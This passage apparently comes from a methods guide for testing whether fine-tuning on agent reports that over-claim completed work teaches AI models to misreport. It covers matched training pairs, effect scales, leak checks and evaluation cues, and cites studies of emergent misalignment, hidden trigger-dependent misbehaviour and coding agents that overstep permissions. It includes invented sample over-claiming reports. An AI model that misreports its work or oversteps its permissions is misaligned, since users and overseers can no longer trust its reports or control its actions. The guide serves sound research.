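The middle formula gives the difference in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a rate of 40% has odds of 0.4/0.6, or two to three. For the late checkpoint, the difference is ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 1.90 + 2.31, or about 4.2. For the early one, it is −0.41 + 1.15, or about 0.75.

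The last formula comes from EMERGE, where Domingues and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta_b(D) = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)}.$$

Here $r_b(M)$ is the rate of behaviour $b$ in the base model and $r_b(M')$ is the rate after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The result is the change in rate as a share of the headroom, which is the distance between the base model's rate and 100%. The following table uses the lower rate of each pair in place of the base model's rate, and its last three rows are invented.

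| Comparison | Rates | Percentage points | Log-odds | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, late checkpoint | 9% and 87% | 78 | 4.21 | 0.86 |
| o3, early checkpoint | 24% and 40% | 16 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Invented experiment | 30% and 40% | 10 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Rare behaviour | 5% and 15% | 10 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| Common behaviour | 85% and 95% | 10 | 1.21 | 0.67 |

Percentage points are the easiest unit for a user to interpret. A difference of ten points means ten more over-claiming reports in every hundred, whatever the starting rate. The average of the differences across tasks also equals the difference between the models' average rates. Suppose the first model over-claims on 5% of attempts at task A and 72% at task B, and the second model on 28% and 95%. The difference is 23 points on each task and 23 points between the averages, 38.5% and 61.5%. In log-odds, the difference is 2.0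 on each task but only 0.94 between the averages. A researcher who reports log-odds must therefore say whether she averaged across tasks before or after converting to log-odds.

The case for log-odds is that the starting rate limits how far a behaviour can move in percentage points. A behaviour with a rate of 2% cannot fall by ten points, however strong the training. Højmark and colleagues use log-odds for this reason, and because their three coding features start from different rates. A given change in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting rate.

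The log-odds are infinite, however, when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The team avoids this by estimating each rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ of $n$ samples show the feature. The adjustment is usually tiny with 300 samples, but with five attempts per task it can largely determine the estimate. If one model over-claims in none of its five attempts and the other in all five, the adjusted rates are 1/7 and 6/7, and the log-odds gap is 3.6. With 300 attempts each, the same pattern would give a gap of 11.4. Rates near zero also make log-odds gaps imprecise, as happened when Kimi K2.5 almost never used one style of error handling on the promise task. The team recalculated its main o3 result in raw rates and found the same upward trend.

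The headroom formula compares behaviours that start from different rates. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the behaviour now always occurs. But a high starting rate can make a modest change look large. In EMERGE, Gemma-4-31B's deception score rose by 0.425 of its headroom. Domingues and colleagues warn that base rates of deception were already 46% to 70%. A score of 0.425 is a rise of roughly 23 percentage points from a base rate of 46%, or 13 points from 70%.

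The formula also treats rises and falls differently. A rise from 10% to 90% scores 0.89, whereas a fall from 90% to 10% scores −8. With two arms, the experimenter can at least use the same headroom for both by measuring each arm from the base model's rate $R_B$. If $R_O$ and $R_A$ are the two arms' rates, the difference between their scores is

$$\frac{R_O - R_B}{1 - R_B} - \frac{R_A - R_B}{1 - R_B} = \frac{\Delta}{1 - R_B}.$$

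A delta of ten points is then worth 0.14 if the base model over-claims at 30%, and 0.25 if it over-claims at 60%.

The experimenter reports her main result in percentage points because she is measuring one behaviour, expects middling rates and wants to know how often a user would meet an over-claim. She also reports the log-odds difference between the overall rates. If the two measures led to different conclusions, for example about which family of tasks shows the largest effect, readers could see that the conclusion depends on the scale.

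### What cancels out of delta

Delta does not depend on where the base model started. Adding and subtracting the base model's rate shows why:

$$\Delta = R_O - R_A = (R_O - R_B) - (R_A - R_B).$$

The brackets contain each arm's shift from the base model. Anything that moves both arms by the same number of points disappears when the experimenter subtracts one shift from the other. The planned rates of 40% and 30% could therefore describe quite different effects of training:

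| Base model's rate | Shift after over-claiming reports | Shift after accurate reports | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +20 points | +10 points | 10 points |
| 35% | +5 points | −5 points | 10 points |
| 60% | −20 points | −30 points | 10 points |

In the top row, even the accurate reports made the model over-claim more. In the bottom row, the over-claiming reports made it over-claim less, which could happen if any practice at writing reports improved the model's accuracy.

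The early o3 checkpoint resembles the bottom row. Both copies broke their promises much less often than the untrained checkpoint, including the copy that had learned that the grader rewards completion at all costs. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty and promise-keeping more prominent in both copies. The 16-point gap between the copies does not measure this shared drop.

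At the late checkpoint, almost the whole 78-point gap comes from one copy, in which learning that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate of broken promises to 9%. The other copy, trained on documents in which the grader rewards completion, broke its promise 87% of the time, close to the untrained checkpoint's rate.

An effect shared by both models can also change the gap in percentage points, even when it leaves the gap in log-odds unchanged. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. If the documents had lowered both by a further 3 units of log-odds, the rates would have been about 3.2% and 1.5%. The gap would have been less than two percentage points, but still 0.75 in log-odds. A small delta between two very low rates may therefore mean that both datasets suppressed the behaviour, leaving little room for a difference.

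The experimenter measures each shift on the same 250 tasks, but each shift still combines the effect of the dataset's content with the effect of fine-tuning itself. The neutral fine-tune helps separate these two effects.

An average can also hide opposite effects on different tasks. If delta were +40 points on half the tasks and −20 on the other half, the overall figure would be +10, the same as if delta were +10 on every task. The experimenter therefore also looks at delta in each family, although ten tasks per family give only a rough figure.

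### What to settle before the results are in

The experimenter predicts a positive delta and records the prediction and the order of subtraction in advance. Otherwise, she could present a difference of either sign as the expected one. If the training data made no difference and her test had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the predicted direction, accepting either direction would double that chance to 5%. She would still report a negative delta as a finding that contradicts her prediction.

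She also decides the smallest difference that would matter. This depends on the consequences of over-claiming, unlike the minimum detectable difference, which depends on the experiment's design. She chooses ten percentage points, so her plan uses rates of 40% and 30%. At that difference, someone who reads 20 such reports a week would see two more over-claims each week. A company that processes thousands of reports a day without human review might care about a difference of one point, and would need a much larger experiment to detect it.

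It is hard to judge fairly whether a difference is large enough to matter after seeing the results. A researcher could argue that four points matter or call nine points negligible, depending on which result they hoped for. Without a threshold, they also have no basis for deciding how many tasks to build, and it would be hard to tell whether a delta near zero means that the datasets have no effect worth caring about or that the experiment was too small to find one.

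For the same reason, she fixes the list of tasks, their weights and the scale before either trained model attempts a held-out task. She can still explore the data afterwards. If the two models differ by 35 points on one family of tasks, she reports that she noticed this after seeing the results, and tests it on new tasks from that family.

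## Building two training sets that differ only in how they report

An agent running on the base model attempts 2,000 tasks, and the experimenter saves each attempt up to the point where the agent would write its final report. Both training sets use these saved transcripts, so they contain the same requests, tool calls, tool results and outcomes, and differ only in the final report.

In 800 of the 2,000 transcripts, the agent finishes the job. The accurate report for each says that everything is done, and the over-claiming report adds something that never happened, such as a second round of checks. Including finished jobs keeps the model trained on accurate reports from learning to admit a gap every time.

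The base model drafts one report per transcript, leaving a blank wherever the report would state what the agent did or achieved. The experimenter fills the blanks twice, once from the log and once with at least one false claim. The base model then smooths the grammar of both versions under the same instructions. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), a study of training on false answers, also used the same style instructions for true and false answers, and deleted all instructions before training.

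Deleting requests to exaggerate from the training prompts is important. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that a trait carries over to other prompts much less when the training prompt asks for it. If such a request stayed in one arm's prompts, the model might learn to exaggerate only on request, and the two arms' prompts would no longer match.

The experimenter also checks every report against its log. If either report in a pair fails, she discards both and uses a spare transcript of the same kind. If she instead dropped only the faulty reports, and these were 200 over-claiming reports about unfinished jobs, then unfinished jobs would make up 56% of the over-claiming arm (1,000 of 1,800 examples) but 60% of the accurate arm (1,200 of 2,000).

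During training, a loss mask determines which tokens the model learns to produce. The experimenter masks everything before the final report, so the model reads the transcript but trains only on the report. Domingues and colleagues likewise mask the system message, the user's message and all earlier turns. Both arms use the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. They also share a shuffling seed, so the fiftieth batch contains the same transcripts in each. (Domingues and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. Their main text says that a model and its control share a seed, but an appendix lists the seed as a difference between them.)

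### A badly matched pair and a well matched one

In an invented transcript, a user asks the agent to import 40 customer records from a spreadsheet and compare each one with the original. The log shows that the agent imported all 40, compared 25, found no differences and stopped.

| Pair | Over-claiming report | Accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Badly matched | **Migration complete!** I imported all 40 records, carefully verified every one against the spreadsheet and confirmed that everything matches. Your database is ready to use! | I imported the records but, sorry, I only managed to check 25 of them. |
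| Well matched | I imported 40 records and compared 40 of them with the spreadsheet. The ones I compared all matched. I did not look for duplicate customers. | I imported 40 records and compared 25 of them with the spreadsheet. The ones I compared all matched. I did not look for duplicate customers. |

In the badly matched pair, the over-claiming report has 25 words, a bold headline and exclamation marks, while the accurate one has 14 words and an apology. A model trained on thousands of such pairs could pick up any of these differences. *Inoculation Prompting* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school maths questions, all rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits and used them on unrelated chat prompts.

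The well-matched reports differ in one number. Both truthfully admit that the agent did not look for duplicates, so an admission does not indicate which training set a report belongs to. But if every pair differed only in a number, the model might learn to copy the largest number in the request, so the false claims need to vary. Yang and colleagues sort the claims they studied into misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations, and the experimenter can use all four kinds.

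Agents that over-claim have often done real work. In one of their cases, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and all of them did. The agent had made the edit it described, but the edit did not do what the agent said it would. Most sentences in the over-claiming training reports should likewise be true.

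### What else can differ

Even with shared transcripts, several other differences can enter with the reports or during screening:

| Possible difference | Check |
|---|---|
| Report length | Compare the average and spread of token counts, and redo any pair that differs by more than 10% |
| Confident tone | Have raters score tone without seeing the log, and count words such as "successfully" and "might" |
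| Formatting | Count headings, bullet points, bold text and emoji |
| Admissions of failure | Count them, and add the same true, unrelated admission to both reports where the numbers differ |
| Share of failed tasks | Recompute it from the logs after screening |
| Author model's style | Use one model and one set of instructions for both reports |
| Surprise to the base model | Measure the initial loss, inside and outside the claims |

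Li and colleagues found that the format of training data can affect how a model behaves after fine-tuning. When they rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment after training fell by an average of 52.5%. However, they changed the prompts as well as the answers, and the changes were far more drastic than adding bullet points or bold headlines, so the figure does not show how much such small formatting differences would matter.

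A researcher who has already built the datasets can split them to test whether a suspected difference between them affects the result. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) did this for four features of the training text, including word count and sentence complexity, by retraining the target and control models on subsets with low and high values of each feature. On the simpler sentences, the misalignment rates were 68.5% for the target model and 42.8% for the control. On the more complex ones, they were 64.9% and 38.8%. The gap is about 26 points both times, so sentence complexity probably did not cause it. This method needs new training runs for every feature and can only test features that someone has thought of.

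The choice of author matters because a model assigns higher probability to text in its own style. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) compares reasoning text written by the model under training with text written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's text was much less probable under the base model, and training on it affected the model's earlier knowledge differently. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that training on text a model generates itself preserves its existing abilities better than training on text from other sources. If GPT-4o wrote the over-claiming reports and the base model wrote the accurate ones, the over-claiming arm might lose more of its general ability, and delta would include the effects of that loss.

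### How surprising the reports are

The initial loss measures how unexpected a report is to the base model before any training. For a report of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the base model gives to token $i$, having read the transcript and the report so far. Suppose each well matched report has 40 tokens, and that 39 of them have an average loss of 1.0 in both versions. After reading the log, the base model gives "25" a probability of 90% and "40" a probability of 2%. Those single tokens have losses of 0.11 and 3.91. The average over the whole report rises only from 0.98 to 1.07, so a comparison of averages would barely reveal the difference.

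That one token can still have a large influence on training. Training adjusts the model's score for the correct token in proportion to $1 - p$, which is 0.98 for "40" and 0.10 for "25". *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls a token a "confident conflict" when the model strongly expected a different one. Models fine-tuned with such tokens excluded from the loss kept almost all of their earlier abilities on the paper's benchmarks.

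The experimenter cannot remove this difference entirely, because the false number is surprising due to the log contradicting it. She can match the loss on the rest of the report and record the loss on the claims separately. She can also use false claims that the base model might have made, by sampling several of its reports on each transcript. If it over-claims 30% of the time on every task, ten reports on one transcript will include at least one accurate report and one over-claim with probability $1 - 0.7^{10} - 0.3^{10}$, or about 97%. Real transcripts vary, and some would yield only accurate reports. The sampled over-claims might also be longer or more cheerful than the accurate reports, so she would still need to match the pairs.

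### Why both arms need the same prompts

EMERGE, the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, includes 49 fine-tuning datasets. Earlier researchers had reported that 41 of these cause emergent misalignment, and 30 of those 41 come with both harmful and harmless completions to the same prompts. The benchmark's main experiments use 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which have a control with harmless completions to the same prompts. The exception is the insecure-code dataset, whose secure-code control contains the same kind of requests but shares fewer than 5% of its prompts with the insecure set.

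When both datasets use the same prompts, the topic, difficulty, wording and length of the input cannot explain a difference between the arms. A control that matches only the topic can show that training on code in general does not cause the effect, but the requests in the secure-code set might still be easier or more clearly worded than those in the insecure-code set. A researcher would have to think of each such difference and measure it.

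In EMERGE, the average shift across all eight behaviours on the headroom scale was −0.023 for the 104 control models and 0.233 for the models trained on harmful completions. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on code in general also contributed to the shift in the insecure-code model. Only one of the eight models reacted this way to the secure set, so a control with different prompts usually led to the same conclusion as a matched one. A researcher who had tested only Ministral could not have known that it was unusual.

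Matching the prompts does not ensure that the completions match in tone or length, so the experimenter also checks the reports. It also does not show which group of models changed. Deception rose by 0.429 in the models trained on harmful completions and fell by 0.114 in the controls, so about a fifth of the gap between them came from training the controls on harmless completions.

### What the base model already believes

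Two equally false training sets can have different effects if one is more plausible to the base model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues studied this with questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite each one three times to make it worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated every version from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and they sorted the answers into five training sets. For example, an answer in the mildest set puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one in the most extreme set has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. A control set contained correct answers.

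The team measured the base model's belief by giving it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to each answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each set and tested it on unrelated questions, including those from the insecure-code experiment. The less the base model believed the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. On the insecure-code questions, this correlation was stronger than 0.8 in all four subjects. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the most extreme.

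The most wrong answers were also the least believable, so these results do not separate the effect of disbelief from that of wrongness. Many of those answers probably also went through more rewrites, which may have changed their style. In a further experiment, the team held the false claim constant. For each of 12 facts that the base model knew, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, they had the author model write two training sets based on the same false claim. For the first, they told it to answer from the claim without admitting that it was false. For the second, they gave it a coherent story in which the claim was true. Training on the second set made the model believe the claim more and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

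The two versions also differ enough in wording that a classifier that only counts words could tell them apart, so some of the difference in results might come from style. Each false set has its own control, though, written in the same way about the true fact. The study covers only models from the Qwen and Gemma families, and it measured broad misalignment rather than over-claiming.

If the pattern extends to over-claiming, delta could depend on how reliably the base model can detect from the log that a claim is false. A missing check is easier to overlook in a 60-page log than in a ten-line one. The experimenter can measure this by asking the base model, for each transcript, whether the agent compared 25 records or 40, and recording the probability of each answer. She asks with the options in both orders and averages the probabilities, since a model may be biased toward the first option.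 The same 2,000 pairs might produce a different delta in a base model that is worse at this task, so she reports these probabilities along with her result.

### Is a matched pair too artificial?

Real over-claiming reports may differ from accurate ones in more than their claims, such as by sounding more enthusiastic or following more careless work. One could object that a dataset without these differences teaches a kind of over-claiming that hardly exists, and that its delta is weak evidence of what training on real logs would do.

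The objection is sound if the experimenter wants to predict the effect of training on real logs. A company deciding whether to remove over-claiming reports from its training data needs to know the combined effect of the reports' false claims, their tone and any careless work that precedes them. It should compare natural sets, made by sorting real transcripts by whether the report over-claims. But if the natural sets gave a delta of 16 points, the company would not know whether to correct the false claims, tone down the language or discard the careless work.

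A matched pair tests the narrower question of whether false claims are enough to teach over-claiming. If it produced a ten-point difference in this invented case, correcting the claims would probably remove much of the problem. The other six points could come from tone, effort or the choice of tasks, or from how these interact with false claims. The experimenter uses matched pairs because she wants to isolate the effect of inaccurate reporting. This makes the data somewhat less realistic, and the base model may also assign a lower probability to a false claim in an unusually flat tone than to a natural one.

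### Auditing the two sets

Before fine-tuning the models, the experimenter tests whether anything besides the claims distinguishes the two sets. She replaces every statement of what the agent did or achieved with a fixed-length marker. She masks true statements as well as false ones, because masking only the false ones would reveal which reports contained them. Then she trains a classifier on the masked reports from 1,600 transcripts and tests it on the other 400. For each test transcript, the classifier is given both reports and has to pick the one that over-claims.

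If the masked reports contain no clue, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 400 pairs the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/400} = 0.025$, so an accuracy between about 45% and 55% is consistent with guessing. If the accuracy were 62%, she would look for the words or formatting that distinguished the reports, fix the pairs and repeat the test on new transcripts. Both reports on a transcript must be in the classifier's training data or both in its test data. Otherwise the classifier might match a test report to the nearly identical report it was trained on and give it the same label, which is always wrong because the two reports have opposite labels. A real difference between the sets could then go unnoticed.

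*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses a similar test on the outputs of trained models. A judge sees a few examples of maths solutions from a fine-tuned model and its base model, then says which model wrote new ones. Accuracy near 50% means the judge cannot tell the models apart. The experimenter can run such a judge alongside a simple word-counting classifier, since each may catch differences that the other misses. Neither can prove that the sets match. The masks also hide any difference in tone or length within the claims, so she compares those separately.

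She also runs the test without masks and with the logs attached. A judge should identify the over-claiming report almost every time. If it cannot, many of the false claims may be too subtle for the model to learn from. Finally, she removes the logs but leaves the claims visible. A classifier will inevitably have some success, because over-claiming reports claim more on average. But if it is nearly always right because those reports contain the word "all", the model could learn to write "all" without learning to misreport its work. Adding more finished jobs, where the accurate report also contains "all", makes that shortcut less useful.

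## Keeping evaluation tasks separate from training tasks

Matched training sets make the two models comparable, but delta measures a reporting habit only if the test tasks are new to both models. The experimenter therefore splits the tasks into training and test sets before collecting transcripts or writing reports.

She assigns whole families of tasks, not single tasks, to either training or testing. Suppose she instead made 30 tasks from each of 75 templates and drew 250 of the 2,250 at random for testing. For each test task, the training data would then contain about 26 others from the same template. A model could repeat what it had learned about that template, and delta might largely measure memory.

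In the invented experiment, she plans 85 families. Fifty supply the training data, with 40 transcripts each. Ten form a development set for tuning the tasks and the scoring rubric, and 25 form the final set of 250 held-out tasks. Ten of the final families come from a few domains she keeps out of training entirely, such as translation and library research. The other 15 come from the two domains she also uses for training, office records and software maintenance. She assigns families within those two domains at random, since she might otherwise save her neatest scenarios for the final set.

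If she split the tasks later, she might write training reports with the test tasks in mind. She would also have to discard 40 pairs of reports for every family she removed from training.

Tasks with different templates can still belong together. One task might ask for a bug fix and another for new documentation in the same code repository, so the agent reads the same files and runs the same tests in both. If a language model wrote the task descriptions, tasks from one generating prompt may also share names and plots. The experimenter lists the template, repository, documents and generating prompt of every task, and a program puts any two tasks that share an entry into the same family. If tasks A and B share a repository, and B and C share a template, all three belong to one family. A single widely used document could merge half the tasks this way, so the experimenter gives each family its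 own materials from the start.

### Looking for leaks

The list includes only overlaps that somebody recorded, so she also checks the requests and files of the held-out tasks against everything in the training transcripts and reports.

The simplest method searches the training data for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) that also appear in the test items. *MixtureVitae* (2025), a paper on an open training dataset, describes a typical version. A program converts the test items to lowercase, removes common words such as "the", and stores every run of 13 words in the text that remains. It discards runs that come from standard exam instructions and other boilerplate, then searches the training data for the rest. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, uses runs of eight and says that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

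This method can also miss tasks made from the same template. If a template has a name, date or number after every ten words, two tasks made from it may not share any run of 13 words. The experimenter therefore replaces names, dates and numbers with placeholders before searching. She also removes tool descriptions and standard error messages, which would otherwise produce matches between almost any two agent transcripts.

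Embeddings can find some of the paraphrases that n-grams miss. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) used embeddings to select the 100 closest training texts for each test item, then reviewed those texts for duplicates in substance. Standard decontamination methods removed few of the duplicates confirmed by this review. The true number is probably higher, because searching beyond the closest 100 would very likely have found more for at least one benchmark.

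Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so they can miss tasks that use the same trick in different settings. A task about accounts with an unreadable bank statement and one about a warehouse with an unreadable delivery note might have quite different embeddings. Embeddings also flag many harmless pairs that merely share a topic, so somebody has to read the closest pairs and decide which are harmless. Checking the five nearest training transcripts for each of the 250 held-out tasks means reading 1,250 pairs, which takes about 40 hours at two minutes each.

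A judge can do part of this reading. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on two open models, describes a pipeline that shortlists suspicious training samples and passes them to a judge. The judge separates direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods from pairs that only share a style. The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, but these matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. Because a small share of the training data can affect a much larger share of the test, the experimenter counts both the training transcripts and the held-out tasks that have a match.

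Nemotron's developers also tested their pipeline on contamination they had created. The experimenter can do the same by hiding 20 paraphrased held-out tasks in a copy of her training data. If her checks find only 12, she knows they miss many paraphrases. When she finds a real leak, she replaces the training transcript and both of its reports, so the arms stay matched.

These checks don't cover the base model's original training data, which is often unpublished. Both fine-tuned models start from that base model, so earlier exposure to a test task is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

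### Four distances from the training data

Suppose one training family asks the agent to import customer records from a spreadsheet and compare them with the original. The experimenter can then test the models at four distances from it:

| Distance | Example of a test task | What a positive delta supports |
|---|---|---|
| New items from a trained family | Import supplier records from another spreadsheet and compare them | The models learned from the training data |
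| New family, same domain | Reconcile a club's accounts when one bank statement is unreadable | The habit does not depend on a trained template |
| New domain | Translate a manual in which some pages are damaged | The habit extends to other kinds of agent work |
| New format | In a chat, check twelve quotations against a pasted essay that breaks off too early | The habit does not depend on tool calls or formal reports |

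A grader can detect over-claiming in the chat task from the conversation alone, without a tool log. For example, if the pasted text ends before the last four quotations but the model writes that it checked all twelve against the essay, the grader can see that the claim is false.

New items from the task families used in training help explain a null result, though they don't measure generalisation. If delta is 50 points on these items and zero everywhere else, the models learned a narrow habit. If delta is zero on these items too, the training probably failed, and the other zeros are little evidence about whether over-claiming spreads.

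Two of EMERGE's 13 main training datasets directly teach a behaviour that the benchmark also measures, one hallucination and the other sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues score the taught behaviour separately and use it to check that training took effect. On the headroom scale, hallucination training shifted hallucination by 0.995 in Ministral-3-14B, 0.010 in Gemma-4-31B and 0.000 in Qwen3.8-27B. Because even the taught behaviour barely changed in Qwen, its near-zero score for emergent misalignment is hard to interpret.

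Domingues and colleagues removed the subjects in Qwen's training data from the test, which left 23 of the 400 hallucination questions. The check therefore does not show whether Qwen failed to learn the behaviour or learned it only for those subjects. New questions on the trained subjects could have distinguished the two explanations.

The experimenter adds 50 new tasks from trained families and 50 chat tasks, and reports both groups separately from delta. She also breaks delta down by distance from the training tasks. If delta were 16 points in the 15 families from trained domains and one point in the ten families from new domains, the average would be (15 × 16 + 10 × 1)/25 = 10 points. A reader who saw only the average might wrongly expect a ten-point difference in a new domain such as translation.

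These distances reflect human ideas of similarity, which may differ from the model's internal representations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared prompts by their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They found the main directions in which the training prompts' activations varied, then calculated how much of each test prompt's activation lay along those directions. When they used each prompt's last-token activations, test prompts with more overlap tended to shift more like the training prompts during fine-tuning.

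The experimenter can calculate the overlap before fine-tuning, so she could use it to check her ordering of the tasks. It would be a rough guide at best, because Zhang and colleagues related the overlap to changes in activations, and nobody has shown that it predicts over-claims.

### How EMERGE removes the training domain

EMERGE applies a strict version of this separation to existing test questions. Domingues and colleagues collected 3,202 items from established benchmarks, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy.

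GPT-5 assigned each item to one of 15 subject categories, such as code, health or law, with "other" for items that had no clear subject. When its confidence was below 0.6, the researchers ran the classification five times and took the majority label. They then reviewed all 3,202 labels by hand.

Before testing a fine-tuned model, the researchers remove every evaluation item whose subject matches the model's training data. For a model trained on insecure code, they remove 51 of the 400 dangerous-content items because those 51 ask for malware or other code. Without this filter, a model that had only learned to write bad code could look broadly misaligned. They also score the base model on only the remaining items, so both models answer the same questions.

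A single training example is enough to remove its subject from the test, so a training set that covers many subjects can remove most of them. One dataset of malicious answers has 4,681 examples, and the three about cars remove every car question. In total, this dataset removes every subject except mathematics, which eliminates nearly half of the test items. Most of the remaining items are labeled "other", which the filter never removes.

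The researchers drop a behaviour for a dataset if fewer than 100 items remain for it, because they consider the rate too noisy. Only 49 of the 400 weapons items remain for the dataset of wrong science answers, so its average covers seven behaviours. The three datasets with the broadest subject matter each lose three behaviours. A difference between two datasets' averages may therefore partly reflect which behaviours each average includes.

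To see whether this affected their ranking of models, the researchers ranked the models again using only the items that remained for every dataset, which was possible for five behaviours. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.905 with the original, and only models with similar scores changed places.

The experimenter can avoid most of this loss because she writes her own training data. If one of her 2,000 training transcripts turns out to involve translation, she can replace it and keep translation as a new domain. A researcher who uses someone else's dataset often has to remove test items instead.

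Filtering evaluation tasks by subject cannot remove every resemblance to the training data. For example, a researcher can ask the model to answer a question about boredom inside a Python template. The filter would keep that question because its subject is not programming, but its format resembles the training data of a model fine-tuned on code.

### Effects that appear only near the training data

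Dubiński and colleagues used such prompts to show how a test on distant questions can miss an effect. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the models ordinary questions in two versions, such as how to make a quick buck and how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless chat data, then asked them the same unrelated questions with and without an instruction to fill in a template and answer as a Python string. They also retested models trained on the educational dataset by placing the questions in a prompt about preparing class materials.

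| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers to plain questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% poisonous | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Educational | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question and trained several models with different seeds in the last three settings. The cues alone do not seem to cause the misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the class-materials prompt, and GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave none with the coding prompt. But the effect varies between models. GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the class-materials prompt.

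Most of these models would have seemed safe to someone who tested them only on plain questions. The rate of misaligned answers to those questions stayed low even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. Models trained only on insecure code do give misaligned answers to plain questions, so mixing in a little harmless data was enough to hide most of the effect.

The experimenter does not dilute her over-claiming reports with other data, so the effect is less likely to disappear entirely on distant tasks. She should still test the models both with and without the training cues. All her training transcripts begin with the same system message (standing instructions that precede the user's request) and ask for a final report under the heading "Work completed". In the main test she uses new wording for both. She then runs the same 250 tasks again with the training wording, which adds 1,250 reports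 per model.

Suppose the two arms over-claim at 31% and 30% with the new wording, and at 55% and 30% with the training wording. Delta is one point in the first case and 25 in the second. The training data did teach over-claiming, but the habit depends heavily on the training wording. Both arms trained with that wording, so its familiarity alone cannot explain the gap. She needed to test the training wording to detect the effect and the new wording to see how little it spreads.

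She cannot test every cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a system message that called the assistant malicious and evil. Those models also misbehaved when the test message asked for a truth-seeking AI, a cue few researchers would have thought to try. A delta near zero therefore applies only to the prompts she tested.

### Prompts that suppress the behaviour

The wording of a test can also prevent the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do more than the user asked, for example by deleting the only copy of some passwords while tidying a folder. Their first scenarios stated what the agent had permission to change. They then made a second version of 76 scenarios by removing only that statement from each.

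Running the model GLM-4.6, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios with the statement and in 13 (17.1%) without it. If the statement made no difference, each of those 13 changes would have been as likely to go the other way, and the probability that all 13 would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.00024. With two other models, the rate rose from 3.9% to 21.1% and from 3.9% to 15.8% when the statement was removed.

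The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When the team varied four other features of the scenarios at the same time, the 17.1-point effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. For another model, a repeat with a different seed gave 6.6% without the statement instead of 21.1%. The researchers also chose the 76 scenarios by hand, and they treat the larger figures as an upper bound on the effect.

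Zhu and colleagues' four-field form could hide a difference in over-claiming in the same way. The experimenter therefore uses an ordinary request for a report in her main test and can measure the effect of stricter instructions separately.

Qu and colleagues also check that each scenario separates cautious from reckless behaviour. They run three scripted patterns of behaviour through it and reject the scenario unless the most reckless pattern triggers violations that the most cautious one avoids. The experimenter can adapt this check by writing one accurate and one over-claiming report for each task. If the scoring procedure gives both reports the same label, the task cannot contribute to delta and she has to repair it before the test.

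### A development set and a final set

The experimenter needs to try out her tasks first, because some will be too easy, some requests will confuse the agent, and the rubric will not cover every report. She fixes these problems on the ten development families, using the base model to set the difficulty. She then applies what she has learned to the 25 final families, which she leaves unopened until both arms have finished training. Some of the final tasks may turn out to be too easy or too hard, but she accepts this to keep the test unbiased.

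The two sets must not share task families either. If she tuned the rubric on ten sets of accounts and tested it on ten more from the same template, she would be testing the rubric on the template it was fitted to.

Each extra look at the final set raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the true delta is zero and a single test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the predicted direction. If the researcher tries ten versions of the rubric or the task list and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. Versions that share most of their reports would give similar results, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 2.5%.

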